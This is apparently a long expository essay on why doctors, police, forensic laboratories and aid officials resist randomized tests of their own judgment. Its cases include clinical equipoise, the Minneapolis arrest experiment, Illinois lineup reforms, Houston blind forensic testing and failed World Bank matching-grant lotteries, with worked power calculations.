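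Taken strictly, this argument rules out nearly all trials, since an experienced doctor nearly always leans one way. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed instead that a trial is ethical when the expert community disagrees about which treatment is better, even if each doctor has a favorite. He called this disagreement *clinical equipoise*. Under this standard, the evenly divided prostate specialists could all have enrolled patients in good conscience.

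Four surgeons interviewed for *Facilitating trial recruitment*, a paper about a trial of surgery for injuries, preferred one of the two treatments but still randomized patients. One said that a surgeon always has an opinion, but that it is acceptable to randomize "because as a group we don't know."

The cost to a patient of ignoring her doctor's preference can be small. Suppose a doctor is 70% sure that treatment A saves two more patients in a hundred than treatment B, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the reverse is true. By the doctor's own estimate, choosing A over B gains the patient

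$$0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.8$$

percentage points of survival. Randomization gives her A half the time, so it costs her 0.4 points, or four chances in a thousand. A doctor who is 95% sure that A saves ten more in a hundred would be costing her 4.5 points, and few people would ask that doctor to toss a coin.

If half of the profession prefers A and half prefers B, a patient's treatment already depends on which doctor she happens to see. About half of patients get the worse treatment whether or not anyone runs a trial, but only a trial can show which treatment is worse. Freedman's defenders can fairly argue that this division is evidence that each doctor is overconfident.

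Untested practice also puts patients at risk, sometimes for decades. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for most of the twentieth century before a trial showed that a smaller operation worked as well. In 1995 Tannock called the American use of high-dose chemotherapy with stem cell support for breast cancer "preposterous," because there was no evidence that it lengthened lives. The treatment was harsh and sometimes fatal. Trials of it were enrolling slowly, partly because patients could get it without joining one. Some insurers refused to pay for it outside a trial. Tannock admitted that this raised ethical questions, but thought it a sensible use of limited money. The trials eventually showed no overall gain in survival.

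These replies work best where doctors disagree about a whole class of patients. They work less well for the anesthesiologists, who were worried about one frail person with a particular condition, or for patients with firm wishes. In *The challenge of equipoise*, staff on a trial comparing mastectomy with a smaller operation said some women refused randomization once they heard about it. They reasoned that a surgeon willing to randomize them to the smaller operation must think it safe, so they asked for that one. A patient who makes that choice has understood her options, and her doctor can't oblige her to accept random assignment, even if the profession is uncertain which operation is better.

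This kind of resistance can often be reduced. Davies and colleagues describe a program in which researchers record or observe recruitment conversations in a struggling trial, identify where they go wrong and train the staff. More than 30 trials had used it by 2020, including some on questions that doctors had thought impossible to randomize. This suggests that the objections were not purely moral, since coaching doctors on how to explain a trial would then have made little difference.

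### Cochrane's two reports

The best-known story about doctors' double standards on trials comes from the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane. In the 1960s, hospitals were opening coronary care units, where staff monitored patients after a heart attack and could restart a stopped heart. A team led by H. G. Mather, a doctor in Bristol, ran a trial comparing hospital treatment that began in such a unit with home care by a family doctor.

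Cochrane tells the story in his autobiography, *One Man's Medicine*, published posthumously in 1989. Early results showed slightly fewer deaths among the patients treated at home, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. Before a committee meeting he prepared two versions of the report, one with the numbers reversed, and showed the reversed one to some cardiologists. Believing that home care was killing people, they called him unethical and demanded that he stop the trial at once. He then gave them the real figures and challenged them to say, just as firmly, that the coronary care units should close, but they fell silent.

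The evidence for this scene is Cochrane's own account, which he wrote many years later. He was a gifted storyteller with a low opinion of medical certainty. The trial itself is well documented. Mather's team published early results in 1971 and fuller ones in 1976, covering 450 men under 70 who were randomly assigned to treatment at home or in hospital. After 28 days, 12% of the men treated at home and 14% of those treated in hospital had died. After 330 days, the figures were 20% and 27%. Both differences favor home care, as in Cochrane's account, but neither is statistically significant by the usual standard.

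The published results also show that the real cardiologists would have had good reasons not to close their units. By the formula in the first section, a trial with 225 men in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if hospital care cut early deaths from 14% to about 6%, so it could easily have missed a smaller but valuable benefit. The 450 men were also fewer than a quarter of those the researchers had considered. Doctors and families had decided where to treat the rest, who included more men with dangerously low blood pressure. Mather's team concluded only that home care was proper for many patients, particularly older men and those with uncomplicated attacks. Hospitals have since gained treatments, such as clot-dissolving drugs, that make the comparison out of date.

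If the cardiologists reacted as Cochrane described, their mistake was to treat a meaningless difference as decisive when it favored their own units. The story can be believable even though the difference justified no action in either direction. To guard against this mistake, many modern trials have a committee agree, before anyone sees results, on how large a difference would stop the trial, and apply the same limit whichever treatment is ahead.

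### Fifty students the interviewers had turned down

Cochrane's trial tested where patients were treated. Medical schools also make thousands of consequential judgments about people, and have long relied on interviews to make them. They rarely find out whether their interviewers choose well, because rejected applicants go elsewhere. *The roles of personal interview and cognitive abilities at admission* reports that students with high interview ratings at one school later earned high ratings on the wards. The paper acknowledges that it cannot show how many rejected applicants would have done as well, and predicts that few would agree to take part in a study.

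The missing comparison came about through a political accident in Houston. In 1979 the University of Texas medical school there had already chosen its class of about 150 when the state legislature required it to admit 50 more. The *Timeline* of the school, now McGovern Medical School, confirms that the state was funding classes of 200 by that year. The best remaining applicants had by then accepted places at other schools, so the extra 50 came from near the bottom of the roughly 800 people the school had interviewed and ranked. Most of them had no offer from any other medical school.

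DeVaul and colleagues (1987), in *Medical School Performance of Initially Rejected Students*, followed both groups through medical school and the first year of training afterward. They found no meaningful difference in dropout rates, grades or clinical performance. Differences in academic record and background explained less than a third of the gap between the groups' original rankings. Most of the rest reflected the preferences of interviewers and the admissions committee, and those preferences had not predicted anything the school measured.

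This was a *natural experiment*, in which an outside event created a useful comparison without a researcher assigning people to groups. In a randomized evaluation, the school might have filled half its places by interview ranking and half by lottery among qualified applicants. The Houston groups differed in whatever had led interviewers to rank them differently, and in other ways too. The late group had received an unexpected second chance, which may have made them work harder. But other schools had also passed most of them over, which should have made them weaker, so it is surprising that they kept up.

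The Houston study was small enough that it could have missed a modest skill in the interviewers. If 90% of the 150 students in the first group had passed some test, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a lower pass rate among the 50 in the second group only if that rate was about 73% or lower. All 800 applicants had also passed a first screening on paper, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a school admitted people at random from everyone who applied. Interviewers may also look for qualities that grades and supervisors' ratings miss.

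A Swedish comparison gives that last point some support. The Karolinska Institute in Stockholm admitted some students on academic merit and others through a written test and an interview. *Comparison of communication skills between medical students admitted after interviews* found no difference in academic results, but suggested that interviews may reduce the number of students who communicate poorly. The professor who initiated the study had chaired the interview committee for seven years, so at least one person in charge of a selection process was willing to examine it, though he had a stake in a favorable answer.

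Of the six explanations, having too few decisions to study is the hardest to apply to medical schools. They admit large classes every year, teach everyone the same courses and grade them for years afterward. A lottery for the last few places, among applicants whom the interviewers rated almost equally, would let schools test the interviewers' judgment every year without giving up much. Houston got its evidence without planning a test, because legislators wanted more doctors.

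## Policing: arrests, lineups and forensic examiners

Police officers have far less experience with randomized trials than doctors do, but in 1981 a group of Minneapolis officers agreed to have their arrest decisions made at random. Since then, police forces have also tested ways of showing suspects to witnesses, and a crime laboratory in Houston has tested its examiners by disguising test material as real evidence.

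### Arrest by lottery

In the early 1980s, police seldom made an arrest for a minor domestic assault. Officers usually talked to the couple or told the man to leave for a while. Clinical psychologists thought police should mediate, while women's groups wanted them to treat the violence as a crime. *The Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment* (Sherman and Berk, 1984) describes how the city's police department and the Police Foundation, a research charity, compared arresting the man, talking to the couple and sending the man away.

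Officers carried a pad of report forms in three colors, arranged in random order. The colors stood for arrest, sending the suspect away for eight hours, and giving advice, which could include mediation. When officers came to a minor assault with the suspect and victim both still present, they were supposed to take the action matching the top form. Researchers then followed the case for six months through police records and interviews with the victim.

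Officers did not always follow the form:

| Response the lottery drew | Cases | Officers carried it out | Officers made an arrest instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 92 | 91 | – |
| Advice | 108 | 84 | 19 |
| Sending the suspect away | 114 | 83 | 26 |

The rules allowed some of these extra arrests, for example when a suspect attacked the officers. But these arrests moved the most aggressive men out of the two groups given milder treatment. If researchers compared the men who were arrested with the rest, arrest would look less effective than it was. Researchers usually avoid this bias by comparing the groups as they were randomly assigned, regardless of what the officers did.

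The pads also let officers see the next color before they reached the door, so anyone who thought it unsuitable could leave the case out of the study. The researchers sent observers on patrol to watch for this, but eligible cases were so rare that observers rode for weeks without seeing one. If the skipped cases were mostly violent men due to receive advice, the advised group was less violent than it should have been, and arrest again looked worse than it was. Other patterns are also possible. Three officers supplied almost 28% of the cases, and most of the others handed in only one or two.

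The approximate shares of suspects who were violent again within six months were:

| Source | Arrest | Advice | Sent away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police records (314 cases) | 10% | 19% | 24% |
| Victims who gave all the interviews (161) | 19% | 37% | 33% |

Arrest did best on both measures, but the evidence was weaker than it looks in the table. The only statistically significant gap in the police records was between arrest and sending the man away, and the only one in the interviews was between arrest and advice. By the formula in the first section, a trial needs about 240 suspects in each group to tell 10% from 19% reliably, and Minneapolis had about 100 per group. About half of the victims dropped out of the interviews or never began them.

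Sherman and Berk thought police should probably make an arrest in most such cases. They cautioned that Minneapolis kept most arrested men in jail overnight, which other cities might not do, and that the researchers' regular calls to victims may have deterred some men. They advised state legislatures not to require arrest in every case until other researchers had looked for groups of men whom arrest might make more violent.

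### Why the chief and his officers agreed

Lawrence Sherman, who directed the project, describes how it won approval in *Anthony V. Bouza and the Founding of Evidence-Based Policing* (2024). Minnesota had just given officers the power to arrest someone for a domestic assault they had not witnessed. The mayor wanted them to use it, but many officers were reluctant, partly because they believed that an arrest could provoke more violence. The police chief, Anthony Bouza, sided with the mayor but knew it would be hard to change what officers did. He presented the experiment to the city council as a step toward using the new power and avoided saying that he wanted to arrest people by lottery. The council approved it unanimously.

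The lottery gave supporters of arrest far more arrests than usual, in about a third of cases, and spared doubters from making arrests in the rest. Officers also helped write the rules at a three-day retreat, and 33 of the 34 whom the researchers first invited joined. A federal grant paid for the study and the researchers did the interviewing, so the study required little more of officers than an extra form.

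Sherman wrote this account after Bouza's death, about a chief he had worked with and admired, so it may leave out less flattering reasons. But Bouza did take a risk. The director of PERF, an association of police leaders, notes in the tribute *Remembering a chief who showed how research can improve policing* (2023) that Bouza could have lost his job if a randomly handled case had gone badly and the public had found out.

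He had less to fear from the result, because if arrest had failed, the new law would have looked bad but his officers would not. The experiment assigned each group a fixed response, so it compared arrest with its alternatives but did not measure how well officers choose among them. A fourth group, in which officers decided as they normally did, would have tested that.

### A policy that spread before the replications

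Sherman gave the early results to *The New York Times* in April 1983. He arranged for the final results to come out on a holiday weekend in May 1984, when there would be less competing news, and more than 300 newspapers carried them. In *The Impact of Research on Legal Policy*, Sherman and Cohn followed 117 police departments in large American cities. The share that preferred arrest for minor domestic violence rose from 10% in 1984 to 43% in 1986. By then, 45% of the departments that had heard of the experiment said it had influenced their policy.

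The experiment was one of several causes. A federal task force had recommended arrest, a television film had drawn attention to battered women, and a Connecticut police department had paid $1.9 million to settle a lawsuit over its failure to make arrests. Some departments may also have decided to get tough first and then looked for a study to support the decision.

Lempert, in *Humility Is a Virtue*, admired the experiment but objected to the publicity. He had warned in 1984 that departments might be adopting a policy that did more harm than good, and he wanted researchers to replicate the result first. Sherman and Cohn replied that they had found no sign that medicine waits for replications either. They also argued that publicity made replication possible, since the number of departments in their survey willing to repeat the experiment rose from 12 to 26 in a year. But publicity also hindered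 replication in some places, because a state that required arrest in every case could no longer allow random assignment.

In a 2009 speech to the American Academy of Political and Social Science, Sherman said that 28 states had passed such laws and that this was the policy change he regretted most. He recalled a federal official telling him "it's a good thing your study got the right result," because otherwise the official would have attacked its methods.

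### Five more cities

The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, paid for replications in five cities. Seventeen police agencies competed to take part, even though the program gave departments no extra money. The new studies also closed the loophole in the colored pads by requiring officers to report that a case qualified before they learned the randomly assigned response. In Milwaukee, officers called the research office, where someone opened a sealed envelope containing the assignment.

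There were six experiments, counting Minneapolis. The men assigned to arrest were violent again more often than the others in three cities and somewhat less often in the other three. Maxwell, Garner and Fagan, writing for the National Institute of Justice (2001), thought the results differed partly because each city had counted different cases and outcomes. They pooled the data from the five replications using the same definitions, which gave them 4,032 cases of men who had assaulted their female partners.

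Victims reported that about 36% of the men in the arrest group were aggressive again, compared with 48% of the others. Police records showed a much smaller difference, which could have been due to chance. The researchers concluded that arrest had a modest benefit in all five cities, smaller than the influence of a man's age or criminal record. They found no increase in violence after arrest.

Sherman interprets the evidence more pessimistically. He says that arrest in Milwaukee reduced violence among men with jobs but increased it among men without them, and that three other experiments confirmed this. Both conclusions could be right, because an average benefit can hide harm to some victims. Sherman and Harris (2014), in *Increased death rates of domestic violence victims from arresting vs. warning suspects*, later searched death records for the Milwaukee victims. After 23 years, victims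 whose partners had been arrested were 64% more likely to have died, from any cause, than those whose partners had been warned. Death records don't depend on victims' willingness to be interviewed, but this result comes from only one city.

PERF reports that most of the states and departments that made arrest mandatory because of the Minneapolis experiment have not revised their policies since. About half of the states have mandatory arrest laws, according to a writer in the online magazine Inquest. Researchers still study the effects of arrest, now often with ordinary police records. *Arrest and Dynamics of DV* (Amaral, Dahl and colleagues, 2025) examines cases from the West Midlands in England, where 49% of victims call the police again within a year.

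If Sherman is right about jobless men, an officer's skill at judging whom to arrest could matter a lot. The replications compared arrest with warnings, counseling, restraining orders and other fixed responses, so they did not measure that skill either.

### A lineup test that changed two things

In a lineup, a witness tries to pick out the offender from a group of one suspect and several *fillers*, people the police know to be innocent of the crime. Traditionally, the witness sees everyone at once, and the officer in charge knows which person is the suspect.

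Psychologists proposed two reforms. In a *sequential* lineup the witness sees one person at a time and has to compare each with memory, instead of choosing whoever looks most like the offender. In a *double-blind* lineup the officer doesn't know who the suspect is and so can't give it away. The Illinois legislature ordered a yearlong test of the two reforms together in 2003, according to an article from the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs. Police in Chicago, Evanston and Joliet carried it out and reported in 2006. The Christian Science Monitor's *In police lineups, is the method the suspect?* gives the main results, from which the last row below follows by subtraction:

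| Witness's choice | Traditional lineup | Sequential, double-blind lineup |
|---|---|---|
| Picked someone | 62% | 53% |
| Picked a filler | 3% | 9% |
| Picked the suspect | 59% | 44% |

The reformed lineup looks worse on every line. But the traditional lineups were never blind and the sequential ones always were, so the six-point rise in filler picks combines two effects:

$$6 = \text{effect of showing people one at a time} + \text{effect of blinding the officer}$$

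If officers who knew who the suspect was had been steering witnesses away from fillers, perhaps by telling a hesitant witness to take another look, blinding the officers might have raised filler picks by eight points. Showing people one at a time would then have lowered them by two. If the officers gave no hints, showing people one at a time raised filler picks by the full six points. The Illinois figures fit both explanations equally well. Steering would also explain why witnesses picked the suspect more often in traditional lineups, and some of those suspects may have been innocent.

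A sound test needed either a blind officer in both kinds of lineup or all four combinations of the two reforms, but Illinois ran only two of the four. Police1, a news site for police officers, reported that experts with no earlier stake in the dispute, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, reviewed the pilot. According to the Innocence Project's *Social scientists say Illinois identification report is unreliable*, they concluded that it could not show whether the reforms worked and advised police to involve scientists from the start.

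The two groups of witnesses also differed before the lineups began. Steblay (2011), in *What We Know Now*, examined 100 Evanston reports that came to light through a lawsuit. Witnesses in the traditional group were more likely to have already identified the suspect, which would make them less likely to pick a filler.

Criminal defense lawyers who supported the reforms had sued the police for the data, as Pond (2007) reported in *The Daily Northwestern*. The departments at first refused to release it, according to a press account quoted in the blog post *Lazy Lineup Study*. Sheri Mecklenburg, who directed the pilot, said the suit had only alienated the police and made them less likely to help with field studies. She also told the Monitor that reform advocates resisted the study more than the police resisted trying the new lineups.

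Her complaint has some force. The police tried a method that outsiders had pressed on them, and were sued for it. The critics were right about the design, but they might not have examined it as closely if the results had favored their reforms. The official who congratulated Sherman on his "right result" admitted that he would not have been evenhanded.

Some departments cooperated with researchers anyway. The American Judicature Society, which worked to improve the courts, organized field studies in several cities that assigned lineup methods at random. Random assignment addresses the problem that Steblay found. The society's initial report appears on a reading list for lawyers, the American Inns of Court's *March Team Program Materials* (2012).

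Researchers studying real lineups can't tell from the results who committed the crime. A witness who picks a filler, someone known to be innocent, is wrong, but picking the suspect may be correct or may lead to a wrongful conviction. A lineup method that leads witnesses to pick suspects more often could therefore be better or worse. Psychologists can avoid this problem by staging a crime in front of volunteers, but the volunteers know that nobody will go to prison.

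### Slipping test evidence into casework

A forensic laboratory can make its own evidence, so it can know the right answer in advance. Its staff can fire two bullets from one gun, or leave a known person's fingerprint on a bottle, and submit the evidence as if it came from a crime. Forensic scientists call this kind of seeded test blind testing.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a city laboratory that operates separately from the police, began blind testing its staff in 2015. It announced that staff in three sections no longer knew whether they were handling a real case or a test, and that it wanted to extend this to every discipline (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015). The center makes the mock evidence itself and aims to submit enough to equal 5% of each section's output from the previous year, according to CSAFE, a forensic statistics center at Iowa State University. Houston's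 analysts completed 901 blind cases in the program's early years and recognized only 51 as tests.

*Blind testing in firearms* reports 570 determinations that examiners made about bullets and cartridge cases in 51 blind cases between December 2015 and June 2021. None was unsatisfactory, but examiners called 40.3% of comparisons inconclusive when the correct answer was either "same gun" or "different guns".

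The true error rate can be above zero even when no results are unsatisfactory. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent determinations is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. For 570 determinations, that gives an upper limit of about 0.5%. But determinations in the same case share an examiner and a set of evidence, so they aren't independent. If each of the 51 cases counts as a single trial, the limit is $3/51$, or about 6%. The appropriate limit is probably between these two figures.

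The inconclusive results are harder to interpret. Bullets from real crimes are often badly damaged, and some of the mock evidence was also of poor quality, so a careful examiner should sometimes decline to answer. But an examiner who declined every difficult comparison would make no errors and be of little use to a detective. The laboratory would need to know how many of the 40.3% a skilled examiner could have resolved.

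CSAFE (2025) summarizes a study of 376 fingerprints that Houston's quality staff planted in 144 cases over two years. Examiners first decided whether each print was good enough to search for in a database. The researchers then measured whether print quality affected the examiners' conclusions.

### Why most laboratories use open tests

Few laboratories run blind tests and publish the results. Most give their examiners test kits from an outside vendor, and the examiners know they are being tested. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Results from a Blind Testing Program in Firearms Examination*, explain that these open tests meet accreditation requirements and demonstrate competence. But the tests can't check the rest of the laboratory's work, from receiving the evidence to writing the report, and examiners may take more care on them than usual.

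Laboratories have practical reasons to stop there. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article on the Houston program, treats case managers, the staff who stand between the police and the examiners, as a precondition. Where detectives deal directly with examiners, someone would have to pose as a detective to answer questions about a fake case. Each fake case also requires an invented crime and evidence that would convince an expert. At Houston's target, roughly one case in twenty is fake, which is hard to justify to a victim whose real case is waiting in a backlog.

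Small laboratories would also learn little from blind testing. At Houston's rate, a laboratory that handles 100 firearms cases a year would run five tests a year, and after ten years without an error it could conclude only that its error rate was probably below 6%. Small laboratories could pool their results, but each would first need case managers and convincing mock evidence.

Laboratories may also have a less public reason to avoid blind tests. Under *Daubert*, the US Supreme Court decision in the article's title, judges are to consider a method's known error rate when they decide whether to admit scientific testimony. According to the article, blind tests should supply those rates. But a laboratory that publishes an error rate gives defense lawyers something to use against its examiners, and it has little to gain in court from measuring the rate as long as judges admit the testimony without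 it.

### Which judgments police were willing to test

| Judgment | How anyone knows the right answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Later violence, which police records and interviews capture only partly | 314 in Minneapolis, 4,032 in the pooled replications |
| Lineup | Only picks of fillers are certain mistakes | A year of lineups in three Illinois cities |
| Matching evidence | The laboratory made the evidence | 51 firearms cases and 144 fingerprint cases in Houston |

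A shortage of cases can't be the main obstacle to randomized evaluation in large police forces. Sherman and Cohn estimated that a department like Milwaukee's might make 5,000 or more extra domestic violence arrests a year under an arrest policy. At that rate, it would take about six weeks to reach 588 cases, the number that the proposal committee would need 29 years to collect. Eligible cases were scarce in Minneapolis partly because only a few dozen officers took part and most of them reported very few.

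Lack of ground truth doesn't explain the pattern either. Forensic laboratories have the clearest right answers of the three, yet few run blind tests. Police departments competed to join the arrest experiments, whose outcomes were much harder to measure. Blind tests evaluate the examiners themselves, whereas the arrest experiments tested a policy and the lineup studies tested a procedure and the memories of witnesses. We would expect this pattern from Campbell's argument about self-protection.

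Cost, rather than reluctance to be evaluated, could explain why laboratories avoid blind tests, and examiners do accept tests they know about in advance. An outside body could check this by giving free mock cases to laboratories that already have case managers. If those laboratories still preferred open tests, cost would be a poor explanation.

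## Development aid: seven planned experiments that were never run

Offering a free test is a good way to find out whether cost is the real obstacle. From 2008 onward, economists at the World Bank made a similar offer to six African governments. They wanted to award a common kind of business subsidy by lottery to evaluate its effects, and they brought some of the money for collecting data. The governments agreed to seven experiments, but none was completed. Campos, Coville and colleagues (2014), who had planned the experiments, explain what went wrong in *Learning from the experiments that never happened*.

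### What the officials were choosing

A *matching grant* pays part of the cost, usually half, when a private firm buys something that should help it grow, such as staff training, a quality certificate or a stand at a trade fair. More than 60 World Bank projects have included such grants, totaling over $1.2 billion. The usual justification is that firms buy too little of these things because they can't borrow, don't know what is available, or expect newly trained workers to leave for a competitor.

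If a firm would have bought the training anyway, the grant only gives money to its owner. In one of the countries, a government survey found that 25% of recipients would have done exactly the same thing without the grant, and another 49% would have done it later, on a smaller scale or with a cheaper consultant. Recipients had a reason to say that they needed the money, so the survey may understate how many would have gone ahead without it.

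Deciding which firms get a grant is therefore a judgment, and Campos and colleagues thought that officials often chose wrongly. Officials looked for the firms most likely to succeed, as a private investor would, instead of the firms that a grant would change. Suppose a bakery will grow from ten workers to twenty with or without a grant, while a workshop will stay at five workers without one and reach nine with it. An official who funds the bakery can report ten new jobs, but the grant created none of them, whereas funding the workshop would have created four.

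### The planned lottery

Most of the experiments were to follow the same plan. The program would advertise widely, set a deadline, and check which applicants met basic rules on size, sector and use of the money. If more firms qualified than the program could fund, a lottery would choose among them, and firms that were not chosen could apply again in the next round. Campos and colleagues told officials that this was fair and might reduce the suspicion that grants went to firms with political connections.

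Comparing winners with losers would have measured the effect of the grants. If officials had also scored every applicant before the draw, the same data would have shown whether the firms they scored highest gained more from a grant than the others.

Two programs needed a different design. A South African agency had served firms in order of application since 2004 and was reluctant to turn any away, and Mauritius had already chosen to serve firms in that order too. For both programs, the researchers planned to leave the grants open to everyone and encourage a random selection of firms to apply. They tried this in South Africa, but it didn't work.

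### Why none of them ran

Some projects started so late that the research money ran out, and some governments changed their minds about the lottery. The most common problem was a shortage of applicants. All the programs struggled to find enough eligible firms, so they gave a grant to every firm that qualified and had no comparison group.

That was a reasonable decision. World Bank staff and government officials both need to show that they can spend a loan, and one program had spent only 23% of its money by the halfway point. Campbell's defense of lotteries, that they are a fair way to share out something scarce, doesn't apply when there is money left over, so turning away a qualified firm would have served only the research.

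But the programs had caused some of the shortage. In one country, chambers of commerce helped run the grants. Campos and colleagues believe that the largest chamber saw the grants as a way to please its members. It lobbied for rules that shut out many small firms, which were not members, and did little to reach firms outside its membership. It covered the capital and most of the country's firms, yet it produced far fewer applications than a smaller chamber elsewhere.

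Other programs required audited accounts or several years of formal registration, which most African firms don't have. Some made firms pay the whole bill first and wait for the government to refund half, although the grants were partly meant for firms that were short of cash. When one program halved the minimum yearly sales it required of firms to $30,000 and increased the share of costs it paid, applications rose from about 30 a month to 206.

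The staff who handled applications had little reason to seek more of them, because they earned a fixed wage and each extra application meant extra work. Many also moved on too quickly to benefit if a good result led to a bigger program. In one case, the staff's unit blocked individual performance targets.

Self-protection was clearest in two of the seven programs. Senior officials wanted an evaluation, but the local teams feared that the researchers had come to audit their work and judge their competence, even though the researchers repeatedly told them otherwise. Both programs already had problems, so the teams had reason to worry, and the senior officials decided that the study wasn't worth a quarrel with their own staff.

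In another country, the ministry had agreed to the lottery before street protests led to a cabinet reshuffle. The new minister wanted to use the grants to support chosen industries and stopped the randomization. A government may change its industrial strategy, and its citizens would have to repay the loan, so the minister had a fair claim to direct the money. Neither this minister nor the large chamber of commerce seems to have feared a bad result. They wanted to decide who got the grants, which a lottery would have prevented. None of the six explanations quite covers this motive, which should matter most in decisions about handing out money.

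Short research grants were also part of the reason. They usually lasted two years, with one possible extension, while a matching grant program could take two years just to make its first payment. Campos and colleagues canceled some of the evaluations themselves instead of waiting for more applicants.

This account comes from the people who wanted the trials, though they are frank about their own mistakes. They had warned one funder about delays, changes of mind and low demand, but still expected at least a couple of the experiments to succeed. To avoid embarrassing anyone, they don't say which country did what, so no ministry can easily give its own version. In a shorter World Bank account, *Learning from the experiments that didn't happen*, two of the researchers also mention a more familiar kind of resistance, which they paraphrase as "we're not quite sure if we want to know if this works."

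### How unused grants weaken a test

Even a completed lottery might have shown little. Suppose a grant raises a firm's yearly sales by 20%, from an average of $30,000. Sales differ so much between firms that their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is also about $30,000. The gain of $6,000 is then 0.2 standard deviations. When the outcome is an average rather than a share of correct decisions, the number of firms needed in each group for 80% power is

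$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.842)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 393,$$

or 786 firms in all.

This assumes that every firm offered a grant uses it. One program had approved 165 firms, but by September 2012 only 51 of them, or 31%, had completed the work they applied for. As with the Minneapolis arrests, the researchers would have to compare everyone as the lottery had assigned them, including the firms that dropped out, and the average gain would shrink to $0.31 \times 0.2 = 0.062$ standard deviations. Because the gain is squared in the formula, the required sample grows to about

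$$\frac{786}{0.31^2} \approx 8{,}179.$$

Campos and colleagues give 8,168, and the small difference is due to rounding.

| Share of winners that use the grant | Firms needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 786 |
| 53% | about 2,760 |
| 31% | 8,168 |

None of the seven programs planned to make more than about 1,300 grants a year. The 31% may be too low, since the program had approved some of the firms only a few months earlier, but a more typical figure would still require a very large trial. Campos and colleagues suggest studying similar firms and measuring them often. One experiment on management advice got useful results from only 20 Indian textile firms because it recorded their output every week. Campos and colleagues also recommend testing details of a program, such as whether to refund firms or pay their suppliers directly.

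### A director who wanted the trial

A similar program in the Mexican state of Puebla did run as a randomized trial. Its director had heard of the Poverty Action Lab and wanted to prove that the program worked, partly to help in budget discussions. He told his staff to follow all the researchers' suggestions. Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018), in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, report the results for 432 firms, 150 of which were chosen at random and offered a year of subsidized management consulting. Only 80 accepted, although the firms had signed letters of interest and had to pay just 10% to 30% of the cost.

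The offer raised productivity and the return on assets, and five years later the firms that received it had about 50% more employees. A trial of this size can reliably detect only large effects, so the true gain may be smaller than the estimate.

The director behaved as Pritchett's 2002 model predicts for an advocate who privately expects a good result. Campos and colleagues also credit his education and interest in research, which other programs can't easily copy. If trials mostly happen where a confident director asks for one, the published evidence will make programs of this kind look better than they are. The economist Martin Ravallion (2019) similarly warns that insisting on randomized trials distorts the evidence, because only some programs are suited to them.

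### Whether judges can pick winning firms

Nigeria has come closer to testing officials' choice of firms. Its YouWiN! competition gave grants averaging almost $50,000 to people under about 40 who wanted to start or expand a business. Nearly 24,000 applied in 2011, and after a first screening and a training course, 4,517 submitted detailed business plans. Twenty judges, chosen by a business school and an accounting firm for their knowledge of local business, scored the plans without seeing the applicants' names. The 480 highest-scoring plans, nationally or within their region, won outright. The government was then willing to choose 720 more winners by lottery from the remaining semifinalists.

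McKenzie and Sansone, in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, compared the judges' scores with the outcomes of about 2,100 of the firms three years later. Because researchers surveyed the losers as well as the winners, selective labels were less of a problem than usual. The grants clearly helped, since 94% of winners were running a business, compared with 58% of the others. But in neither group did the scores predict which firms survived, or how much they sold or earned. Among the winners, higher scores went with slightly more employees, but that link weakened after the researchers accounted for grant size.

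Like the officials in the matching grant programs, the judges were asked which firms would succeed, not which ones a grant would change. The results suggest they could not have answered the second question either. If scores are unrelated to sales among both winners and losers, the sales gap between the two groups, which is roughly the grant's effect, must be about the same for high-scoring and low-scoring firms.

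The organizers had checked the scoring. A British business school marked 204 of the plans again, and its average was within 0.4 points of the original on a 100-point scale. The school concluded that the criteria could separate leading plans from less convincing ones. That was true in that the two sets of markers gave similar marks overall, but the re-marking did not test whether the better plans became better businesses.

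Machine learning didn't do much better. McKenzie and Sansone gave three methods 566 pieces of information about each applicant. Even the best models identified only about 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, compared with the 10% that picking at random would find. Simple facts had some predictive power, especially among losing applicants, where able men in their thirties tended to do better, but a government could hardly use age and sex to choose whom to fund.

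The judges may still have been useful earlier on, since judges may be better at rejecting hopeless applications than at ranking good ones. Nearly all the plans in the study came from people who had already passed a first screening, as had the Houston medical school's late admissions. Judges in a smaller competition in Ghana had some ability to predict success. But the Nigerian result weakens the case for refusing a lottery on the ground that officials know which firms deserve the money.

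### Whether trials answer the questions that matter

Some critics think aid agencies would lose little by leaving programs like these untested. Pritchett explained in 2002 why advocates avoid trials, and later became one of the best-known critics of the trials themselves. *Randomizing Development* (Pritchett, 2019) starts from a dispute about whether to give poor Africans chickens or cash. Blattman had proposed a six-country study to compare the two and called it the best investment anyone could make against world poverty. Pritchett thought this would insult leaders in India or Nigeria, who wanted to make their whole country as productive and well governed as Denmark or Japan.

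His main evidence comes from 389 national surveys. The consumption of a country's typical person is associated with more than 98% of the variation in poverty rates, which leaves very little for anti-poverty programs to explain. No country with a median income above about $3,000 a year, adjusted for prices, has more than 10% of its people in extreme poverty. Anyone who calls a trial of chickens the best investment would have to believe that research can hardly ever help countries grow and that trial results usually lead to better programs.

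Part of that close fit is arithmetic, because if a country's median person lives above the poverty line, fewer than half its people live below it. The fit also doesn't show how to raise incomes. Dean Karlan, one of the Puebla researchers, makes this reply in *More evidence won't save development, but it will help the poor* (2026), arguing that economists who study growth could not have predicted that South Korea would become rich and Bolivia would not. He adds that randomized trials made up only about a quarter of published papers in development economics from 2021 to 2025, so they have hardly crowded out other work.

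Pritchett also reports that a colleague who worked for a prime minister arranged a two-hour meeting between the prime minister and prominent researchers who run trials. Afterward the prime minister told the colleague, "Never, ever, waste my time like that again." The story is secondhand and comes from a critic of trials, but it is a rare account of a leader who seems to have found them irrelevant rather than threatening.

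Pritchett also still argues that a simple local comparison can predict a program's effects better than a rigorous result from elsewhere. *“Rely (only) on the Rigorous Evidence” is Bad Advice* (Pritchett, 2023) compares this to choosing trousers for men who exaggerate their height by an inch or two. Believing the men works better than giving everyone the average size, because men's true heights typically differ from the average by about three inches.

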